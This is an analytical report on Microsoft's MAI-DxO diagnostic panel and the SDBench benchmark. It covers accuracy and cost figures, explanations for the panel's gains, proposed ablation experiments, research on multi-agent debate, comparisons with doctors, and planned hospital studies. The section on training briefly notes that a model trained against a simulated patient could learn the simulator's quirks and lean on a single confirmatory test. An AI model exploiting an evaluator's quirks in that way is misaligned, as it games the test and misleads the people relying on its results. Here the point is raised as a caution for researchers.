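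| Corrected by the panel | Spoiled by the panel | Chance of a gain this large by luck | Plausible range for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 0.5% | 1 to 7 points |
| 43 | 30 | 8% | −1 to 10 points |

A reader can't tell from the accuracy figures alone which row is closer to the truth. The number of spoiled diagnoses also matters because a hospital already using plain GPT-5 would want to know how many patients would lose a correct diagnosis when it added the panel, even if more patients gained one.

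The preprint used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. This makes it easier for a gain to count as significant than in the more common two-sided test. Most of the 2025 gains passed a strict threshold of 0.005, so the choice of test probably made little difference to them.

### The pattern across the models of 2025

In 2025, Nori and colleagues found that the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models they tested. Weaker models gained more. The gains were significant for every model except OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

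The no-budget panel raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, a gain of ten cases out of 304 that was not statistically significant. It cut the average cost from $7,850 to $4,735, a 40% saving that was clearly significant. The preprint's abstract reports a 70% saving over plain o3, but that figure is for a budgeted version with 79.9% accuracy. The researchers did not test a system that combined the 70% saving with the no-budget panel's higher accuracy.

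Nori and colleagues say weaker models gain more from the panel because it makes them keep a list of possible diseases and choose tests systematically, which they struggle to do on their own. Stronger models, they say, get "useful discipline" instead. This is plausible, but weaker models would also gain more if the panel corrected the same share of every model's mistakes. Suppose it corrects a fifth of them and introduces no new ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy then gains ten points, while one that starts at 80% gains four, because the weaker model has more mistakes to correct.

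The same arithmetic applies to models stronger than GPT-5. If a model were right 88% of the time on its own, correcting a fifth of its mistakes would add 2.4 points, or about seven cases in 304. Microsoft also ran the panel on GPT-5.5, which IT之家 names as one of the two best performers, along with GPT-5. Showing that the panel still helps would require comparing GPT-5.5's scores with and without it, because the model would presumably score well on its own.

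Nori and colleagues say the panel helps all "sufficiently capable" models, which implies that a model can also be too weak to benefit. A model playing five doctors has to follow long instructions, keep the roles consistent and remember which tests it has already ordered. One that struggles with these tasks might do better with the short prompt.

The gains on models from other companies are good evidence that the design transfers. The team tuned the instructions mainly on GPT-4.1, and instructions that merely exploited that model's quirks would probably not have helped Claude or Llama. The gains also held up on the 56 hidden cases. They could still come from any part of the design, from the five roles to the limit on tests.

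### How the panel found the scurvy

The scurvy case from the *Science* paper is the clearest published example of GPT-5 and the panel investigating different causes. GPT-5 alone pursued nerve disease, which could explain the patient's falls and weak legs. The panel connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test.

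The body needs vitamin C to make healthy collagen, a protein that strengthens gums, skin and the walls of blood vessels. A severe shortage, called scurvy, can therefore cause bleeding, loose teeth and painful, weak legs. Scurvy is uncommon, but it could explain all the symptoms, while a nerve disease could explain only the leg problems and the falls.

A rough calculation shows why that should count for a lot. Suppose that, among patients with a gastric bypass and a poor diet, 5% have a nerve disorder that makes them fall, 2% have some other condition that makes them bruise and bleed, and 1% have scurvy. If the nerve disorder and the bleeding condition are unrelated, only 0.1% of patients have both. Even if only half of the patients with scurvy had all the symptoms, scurvy would be five times as likely as the coincidence. The numbers are invented, but a doctor who looks only at the leading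 diagnosis, and never asks what it leaves unexplained, won't make this comparison at all.

It was reasonable for GPT-5 to investigate the nerves at the start. Gastric bypass can also lead to shortages of vitamin B12 and copper that damage nerves, so two separate problems are more likely to occur together than the calculation assumes. The mistake was to keep pursuing a nerve problem when it did not explain the patient's gums.

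Comparing the two transcripts would show whether GPT-5 never asked about surgery and diet, or had both facts and still favored the nerves as the cause. In the first case, the panel's advantage lay in gathering information, and in the second, in weighing it. That would help identify which instructions are worth copying into an ordinary prompt.

The scurvy case fits 字母榜's view that Dr. Challenger's role is crucial, but Dr. Hypothesis could have produced the same result by listing scurvy third and moving it up once the panel learned about the patient's gums.

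Comparing a single run of each system can also mislead. Suppose plain GPT-5 would diagnose the scurvy in 40% of attempts and the panel in 60%. If each tried once, the panel would be right and the plain model wrong 36% of the time, and the reverse would happen 16% of the time. With 304 cases to choose from, developers looking for an illustration will find some in which their system wins.

### Four explanations for the gain

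The panel differs from the baseline in several ways at once, and each could account for some of the improvement.

Splitting the work among five roles may make the model take steps it would otherwise skip, such as arguing against the diagnosis it favors. The design suggests this explanation, and Nori and colleagues give it when they discuss individual cases.

The panel may improve accuracy by making the language model do more computation. The model writes out a discussion before it acts, and language models often answer better when they produce more intermediate text. The results for o3 and o4-mini fit this explanation, because both already reason at length before answering and neither became significantly more accurate with the panel.

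DeepSeek-R1, the only DeepSeek model in the preprint, is also a reasoning model, yet its gain was significant. Extra thinking time is therefore unlikely to fully explain the gains from the panel, although R1 might still have been reasoning too briefly for cases this hard.

Extra computation is a more likely explanation for the gains of the ensemble of panels. With o3 in 2025, the ensemble diagnosed 21 more cases correctly than plain o3, and this time the gain in accuracy was significant. But this compares several complete panels with a single run of plain o3. A fairer comparison would run plain o3 several times and use a final call to choose among the answers.

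Nori and colleagues considered savings on computing "largely irrelevant" because running o3 cost about $0.15 per case, compared with thousands of dollars for medical tests. That reasoning is sensible for a hospital choosing a system, but it doesn't explain why the system works.

The panel gives the underlying model a better prompt. Physicians helped write the panel's instructions, and the team refined them on 248 cases. The baseline prompt was kept minimal to show what the models could do without special instructions, so any careful prompt might have outperformed it.

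In their preprint, Nori and colleagues suggest that models given a simple prompt fall back on habits from their general-purpose training, and that MAI-DxO may override those habits. A chatbot trained to be agreeable and thorough might well order every reasonable test. If that is the problem, a page of good medical instructions for a single doctor agent could correct it.

**Limits on tests.** The panel could order up to three tests per round, while the baseline could order any number. Batch size alone can affect cost, since the panel spent about a fifth less when it made one request at a time, so the three-test limit may also have saved money. The limit explains the savings better than the accuracy, because it mainly delays tests and cannot give the model new diseases to consider.

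These explanations can all be partly true. A limit on tests could produce most of the savings, and better instructions most of the extra diagnoses. The debate itself would then contribute little to either.

### Experiments that could tell them apart

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving the plain model one part of the panel at a time.

| Version to test | What it would mean if it matched the full panel |
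|---|---|
| Plain model with a limit of three tests and an instruction to save money | The limit and the mention of cost are enough |
| Plain model with as much computation per case as the panel | The gain comes from extra reasoning |
| One doctor with all the panel's instructions and no characters | The content of the prompt matters, and the five roles do not |
| Panel without Dr. Challenger | The devil's advocate adds little |

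The single-doctor version would be the most informative. Its prompt would contain instructions for the model to keep a ranked list of three diseases, look for evidence against the top one, prefer the cheaper of two equally useful tests, check its orders, and reconsider before the final answer, along with any specific medical advice from the original prompts. If this version still performed clearly worse than the panel, the case for role-play would be much stronger.

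The only experiment of this kind in the preprint is the one on batch size. The others would have been cheap. One pass through all 304 cases costs about $46 at $0.15 per case, so removing each of the five roles in turn and running every version ten times would cost about $2,300, plus the cost of running the Gatekeeper and the Judge.

The number of cases would be a bigger obstacle to testing each role than money would be. Suppose removing Dr. Checklist lowers accuracy by one percentage point and changes the result in 10% of cases, some for the better and some for the worse. With one run per case, a study would need about 7,800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running each case several times would reduce random variation within cases, but 304 journal cases may still be too few to rank the five doctors by importance. Removing two or three roles together would be a more realistic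 start.

Antipov notes that nobody has independently replicated the results and that all fifteen authors own Microsoft shares. 박 reports that SDBench has been publicly released, so outsiders can run the first two experiments with their own prompts. For the other two, they would need Microsoft's role instructions, which the open-source imitations of the panel also lack.

### What other work on AI teams suggests

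The closest evidence from medicine mostly supports dividing up the work. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) used records of 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. They split diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and choosing the disease. Systems with a separate agent for each step generally did better than one agent doing everything. But a team made up of the best performer at each step diagnosed only 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 77.4% for one of the top teams.

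The likely reason is that agents have to work with what the others hand them, and an agent that excels at interpretation may do badly with notes in an unfamiliar form. Nori and colleagues cite the study in arguing that developers need to optimize medical agents as a whole. The study also suggests caution about replacing Dr. Challenger with another company's model, which could make the panel worse even though its opinions would be more independent.

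Research on debate in general is less encouraging. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had several copies of a model debate a question, and separated the effect of taking a majority vote on their independent answers from the effect of the copies reading and responding to one another. Across seven benchmarks, the vote alone produced most of the improvement. The researchers also argue mathematically that discussion alone does not raise expected accuracy, because in their model each exchange is as likely to pull an agent away from the right answer as towards it.

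Hangfan Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* that five debate methods often failed to outperform simpler ways of using a single model, even when the debates used more computation. Mixing different models in one debate improved its performance.

The 2025 results for o3 roughly follow this pattern. Accuracy improved significantly with the ensemble, which repeats the whole diagnosis and then selects an answer, but not with the standard panel, which debates without voting.

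Still, most debate benchmarks give every agent the complete question at the start, so the agents can only reason about the information they already have. A diagnostic panel decides what to find out next, and an objection can lead to a question that uncovers a new fact. The panel could not have learned about the bypass and the diet just by debating the leg weakness. Debate may therefore help more in sequential diagnosis than in an exam, and equal-computation tests on SDBench would test this.

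Some of Microsoft's own researchers have already seen a better model outperform an older one that used an elaborate prompting method. Medprompt, which they introduced in 2023, improved GPT-4's results on medical exam questions by showing it similar worked examples, making it reason step by step and combining several answers. A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found in *From Medprompt to o1* that OpenAI's first reasoning model, without any of these techniques, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt. Giving the new model worked examples made its results worse, while combining several answers still improved them but cost more.

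Exam questions don't involve ordering tests, so the precedent applies more to the panel's gain in accuracy than to its savings. A more capable model may learn to look for contrary evidence without being told, but there is no particular reason to expect it to keep testing costs down unless the user asks for that.

### Training a model to investigate

A developer can also try to train the panel's habits into the model itself, as Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did in *Evolving Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*. They first trained one model on health records to predict a patient's test results from what was already known. A second model then practiced on patients simulated by the first, choosing tests one at a time and deciding when to diagnose. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that earn a reward, adjusted the second model's weights according to how well each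 consultation went.

The trained model beat several much larger general-purpose models at choosing tests and reaching the diagnosis. It also beat two systems that, like MAI-DxO, relied on prompting. Neither was MAI-DxO, and the cases came from hospital records instead of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so the result does not show that training would beat Microsoft's panel.

Prompting and training have different weaknesses. An instruction such as "look for contrary evidence" leaves the model to work out how to do it. Training can teach the model which test is worth ordering for a particular mix of symptoms, including patterns no physician has written down. But a hospital can read and edit a prompt in an afternoon, while changing a trained behavior requires more training. The training also has to be repeated for each new underlying model, whereas MAI-DxO's developers could move from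 o3 to GPT-5 and keep the same basic design.

Training also makes the quality of the simulated patient more important, because a model trained on thousands of consultations can learn the simulator's quirks along with the medicine. If a Gatekeeper tended to invent textbook results for the true disease, for example, the model would learn to rely too heavily on a single confirmatory test. Developers could run into this problem with SDBench, whose public release includes a training set.

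A developer could also run the five doctors on a model already trained to investigate. The comparison would be the same as for GPT-5, with the trained model tested alone and with the panel, using equal computation. If training had already taught the model to consider several diseases at once and to stop ordering tests at the right moment, the panel would have fewer mistakes to correct.

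## The comparison with doctors and the step to real patients

The doctors in the *Science* study worked through the same kind of simulated consultation as MAI-DxO. Antipov describes them as general practitioners, hospital doctors and emergency physicians, each working alone. In the main comparison, they could use textbooks and search the internet. On the 304 journal cases, they were right 36.1% of the time, compared with 83.2% for MAI-DxO running on GPT-5. Doctors without reference materials scored 22.3%. On the 325 emergency cases, the doctors scored 46.8% and MAI-DxO 80.3%.

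The lead over doctors depends on which doctors are used for comparison. 박 opens by describing a tool up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors. That figure is 83% divided by 22%, the score of doctors who could not look anything up. The ratio falls to 2.3 for doctors with references and to 1.7 for the emergency cases.

If the two groups of doctors were otherwise alike, reference materials raised their accuracy by 13.8 percentage points. That is about three times what the panel adds to GPT-5 on the same cases. The 2025 preprint had no such comparison. Its 21 doctors worked without outside help and averaged 19.9%, and Microsoft based its claim that year of a fourfold advantage on that figure.

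Antipov doesn't give the number of doctors in the 2026 study or their years in practice. But an unlucky sample of doctors could hardly explain a 47-point gap, so the main doubts are about the conditions in which they worked.

On the emergency cases, the lead over doctors seems to come almost entirely from the underlying model. Сизов reports little difference in accuracy or cost between GPT-5 alone and GPT-5 with the panel. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% either way. The journal cases were different, since there the panel raised GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87% at a slightly lower cost. (With the plain prompt, the newer model did worse than GPT-5.)

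Microsoft's researchers told TechCrunch that gains shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum. On the emergency set, that maximum may be well below 100%, because the recorded diagnoses are sometimes wrong.

### Whether the panel is cheaper than a doctor

The table compares MAI-DxO's average bills with the doctors'. Its last column divides the average cost by the share of correct diagnoses.

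| 304 journal cases, 2026 | Correct | Average estimated cost | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36.1% | $4,725 | $13,100 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 83.2% | $5,431 | $6,500 |
| MAI-DxO, looser budget | 80.9% | $2,241 | $2,800 |
| MAI-DxO, tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 | $1,600 |

The budgeted versions of MAI-DxO were more accurate than these doctors and cost 53% and 72% less. The version that made headlines was also more accurate but cost about $700 more per case, although it cost less per correct diagnosis.

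That measure is reasonable, because a patient pays for tests whether or not they help with the diagnosis. But it puts the doctors at a disadvantage, because a general practitioner who is stuck would normally refer the patient to a specialist before spending $4,725 on tests, and SDBench doesn't allow referrals. A fairer comparison of costs would also hold the doctors to the same spending limits as the budgeted panel.

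Language models appear to spend more than doctors when they work without a budget or a panel. Plain GPT-5 spent 1.8 times as much as the doctors, and Xi's comparison of models and physicians also found higher spending by the models.

### Generalists without colleagues

Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors were not specialists working together. TechCrunch made the same objection, according to both 박 and Сизов, because specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard in a real hospital. The 63-year-old woman with Erdheim-Chester disease would probably have seen a cardiologist, a rheumatologist and a blood specialist, and a pathologist would have examined her tissue. A family doctor who realized something was badly wrong and referred her the same day would have done the job well, but would have scored nothing on SDBench.

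The researchers answered in 2025 that no single specialist covers the range of these cases. Most of the 304 would fall outside a cardiologist's field, for example. This is a good reason not to compare MAI-DxO with one specialist, but it doesn't justify leaving out teams. Researchers could give a random 60 of the cases to small hospital teams and see how close they came to 83%.

Dominic King, who leads health at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in providing care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and the supply. The study's comparison is roughly right for a patient whose only alternative is one busy generalist, but it is less relevant to a patient already in a teaching hospital.

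The objection about specialists is weaker for the emergency cases, because the study included emergency physicians. Doctors in the simulation diagnosed 46.8% of these cases correctly, but that figure needs careful reading because the Judge marks answers against the hospital's own records. The real doctors' diagnoses therefore always count as correct by definition.

The simulation must have lowered the doctors' scores considerably. They couldn't see the patient or ask a colleague, and they worked partly from test results that the Gatekeeper had invented. The Judge may also have marked down some answers that another doctor would have accepted. The figure is a fair measure of how doctors perform on SDBench, but it doesn't show that emergency doctors misdiagnose most of their patients.

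### Text in place of a patient

Antipov notes that MAI-DxO did not have to examine anyone, read a scan or cope with incomplete answers. Human radiologists had already done the skilled work of recognizing the soft tissue around the woman's kidneys and aorta on a scan.

The doctors received the same text as MAI-DxO, but a text-only comparison can still favor a language model, because reading and writing text is all the model has to do and only part of what doctors train for. An experienced emergency physician, for example, may notice from across the room that a patient is gray and sweating, and start treatment before asking a question.

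The researchers can't answer this objection with more simulated cases. King told TechCrunch that the technology is ready for evaluation in real conditions, such as a Boston emergency department on a Friday night.

### False alarms when a disease is rare

Every patient in the journal cases was ill, so testing on those cases could not reveal false alarms. In ordinary practice, even an accurate system can produce more false alarms than correct diagnoses.

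Suppose a system detects a disease in 90% of the patients who have it and wrongly diagnoses it in 5% of those who don't. The table applies these invented figures to 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic, where the disease is common, and 10,000 in general practice, where it is rare.

| Invented example | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 (1 in 5) | 10 (1 in 1,000) |
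| Correct alarms | 1,800 | 9 |
| False alarms | 400 | about 500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 1.8% |

The system performs equally well in both places, but in general practice it raises about 55 false alarms for every case it finds. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, or one healthy patient in 1,100, for half of its alarms there to be correct.

The journal cases may also encourage the panel to suspect rare diseases too often. The journal chooses them because they are unusual, and the team refined the panel's instructions on 248 of them. Any such tendency would have raised the score during that work, and there were no healthy patients among the cases to reveal the drawback.

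The emergency cases partly address this concern, since a system that habitually diagnosed exotic diseases would not match ordinary hospital diagnoses 80.3% of the time. But Antipov and 박 both describe these patients as people admitted through emergency departments. If so, the set leaves out people who were examined and sent home with nothing serious, the group most at risk from a false alarm. A better test would include these patients, accept "no disease found" as an answer, and count how often the panel diagnosed something anyway.

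### Who ran the comparison

The *Science* paper's 15 authors all work for Microsoft and own its shares. Сизов reports that Microsoft already sells dictation and radiology tools to clinicians and regards MAI-DxO as an extension of that business. The company is also training a health model with the Mayo Clinic, for release in 2027.

The authors disclosed their stake in the outcome. It doesn't make the results wrong, but it could have influenced their decisions about how the doctors would work, which prompt the plain model would get, and which cases to use as illustrations. A team with no stake might have included specialists among the doctors, for example.

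Outsiders can check the plain models' scores with the released code. Repeating the doctors' test would be much harder because it requires recruiting and paying physicians to work through hundreds of long cases. The planned hospital study includes an outside partner, though Microsoft will help run that too.

### An earlier test on real emergency records

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston teaching hospital that will host Microsoft's study, has tested diagnostic AI before. Researchers from the hospital and Harvard Medical School, led by Peter Brodeur, published a study of OpenAI's o1-preview in *Science* on 30 April 2026. Part of the study used the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, according to M3 Global Research. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the team graded the model's diagnoses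 at three points, from triage (when staff decide how urgent a case is) to admission.

In the early emergency cases, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians, according to Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* reports that the model was compared with two experienced physicians. With 76 patients, the model's lead over the higher physician score is about nine patients, and the model's score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

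This lead of 12 to 17 points is much smaller than the 33.5 points that separated MAI-DxO from doctors on its emergency cases. The model's age could explain some of the difference, because o1-preview dates from 2024. The task may also explain some of it, because the information in Brodeur's study was already in the chart, while Microsoft's doctors had to get it from a chatbot one request at a time. If that interface slowed or frustrated them, it would have widened the gap without any difference in medical skill. The two studies also used different patients and scoring, so these effects can't be separated.

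Both studies used cases in which the patient's care was already over. In Brodeur's, the model worked from notes by nurses and doctors who had already decided what to record. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises clinicians to treat such models as an addition to their own judgment until the models have been validated prospectively, in studies that enroll patients first and then follow their outcomes.

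### AMIE's conversations with patients

Google and Beth Israel ran a prospective study of that kind with AMIE between April and November 2025 (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). Patients at a primary care practice typed answers to AMIE's questions about their history up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

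AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without extra medical training. It kept a running list of possible diagnoses, much as Dr. Hypothesis does, and a note of the information still missing. It had no panel of doctors and ordered no tests.

A physician watched every conversation live by video call and had instructions to interrupt if the patient or someone else was in immediate danger, if the AI caused serious distress, if there was a risk of clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

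The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. The March 2026 preprint reports 100 patients, while the version in *The Lancet*, announced on 8 October in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), reports 98. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats, and the study had no comparison group, took place at a single hospital and was funded by Google's parent company.

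None of the 98 conversations was stopped, which is encouraging but consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. To show that dangerous conversations happen less than once in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 in a row without one. The patients were also a fairly low-risk group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, did not have English as their main language or had only a phone to type on.

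In the preprint, researchers checked each patient's chart eight weeks later and found the final diagnosis on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%. These figures can't be compared with MAI-DxO's 83.2%, because SDBench accepts only one answer and uses much harder cases. Evaluators who did not know the source of each list rated the diagnoses from AMIE and the practice's own clinicians as similar in quality, but rated the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and more cost-effective.

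However, the clinicians had access to AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so some of their good ideas may have come from it. They could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not. The results are better evidence that a doctor and an AI can work together in a clinic than that one diagnoses better than the other.

### Microsoft's planned study at Beth Israel

King told TechCrunch that patients will receive the hospital's usual care, from triage and specialist consultations to treatment and the decision about whether they can safely go home. Those who consent will also use MAI-DxO. He said Microsoft and the hospital will then compare its recommendations with the doctors'. EconoTimes reports that the doctors' evaluations will be independent. The study will take place in emergency and hospital settings, 박 reports, and King expects it to be the largest of its kind.

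Independent evaluations would avoid the main weakness of the AMIE comparison, but they create a problem if MAI-DxO flags a possibly dangerous condition that the doctors have missed. Telling the doctors immediately would end the independence of the evaluations for that patient, but withholding the finding could cause serious harm. The researchers will need a rule for such cases and someone to apply it. In the AMIE study, the supervising physician could have stepped in. Neither Сизов nor EconoTimes mentions an equivalent role in Microsoft's study or gives a target number of patients.

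Tests are a further difficulty that AMIE's study did not have. If MAI-DxO recommends a biopsy in the hospital and the doctors don't order one, there will be no Gatekeeper to invent the result. The panel would have to continue without it, which it has never had to do in the simulation. The researchers could limit MAI-DxO to results that the hospital produces anyway, but its next step would then depend largely on the doctors' choices. Or they could ask outside specialists to judge whether each recommended test was sensible, which would measure the panel's judgment but not show what the test would have found.

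Researchers testing MAI-DxO on real patients will also have to decide who was right when it disagrees with the doctors. Using the final diagnosis in the patient's chart would favor the hospital's doctors, because they write the chart. An independent group could instead review each disagreement several weeks later, when the course of the illness has made the answer clearer.

The choice of hospital somewhat limits how widely the results will apply, because the records in MIMIC-IV-ED, the source of SDBench's emergency cases, also come from Beth Israel. If MAI-DxO does well there, that will be good evidence that its performance carries over from records to real patients, but weaker evidence that it would carry over to a rural clinic or another country.

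The study can't measure whether MAI-DxO makes patients healthier, because their care won't depend on it. That would take a trial that randomly assigns some patients to AI-assisted care and compares their outcomes with those of the other patients. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider.

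Reports differ on whether Microsoft's study with Beth Israel has begun. 박 wrote on 23 October 2026 that it had, but EconoTimes reported a day later that the study was planned and that Microsoft had not given a start date.
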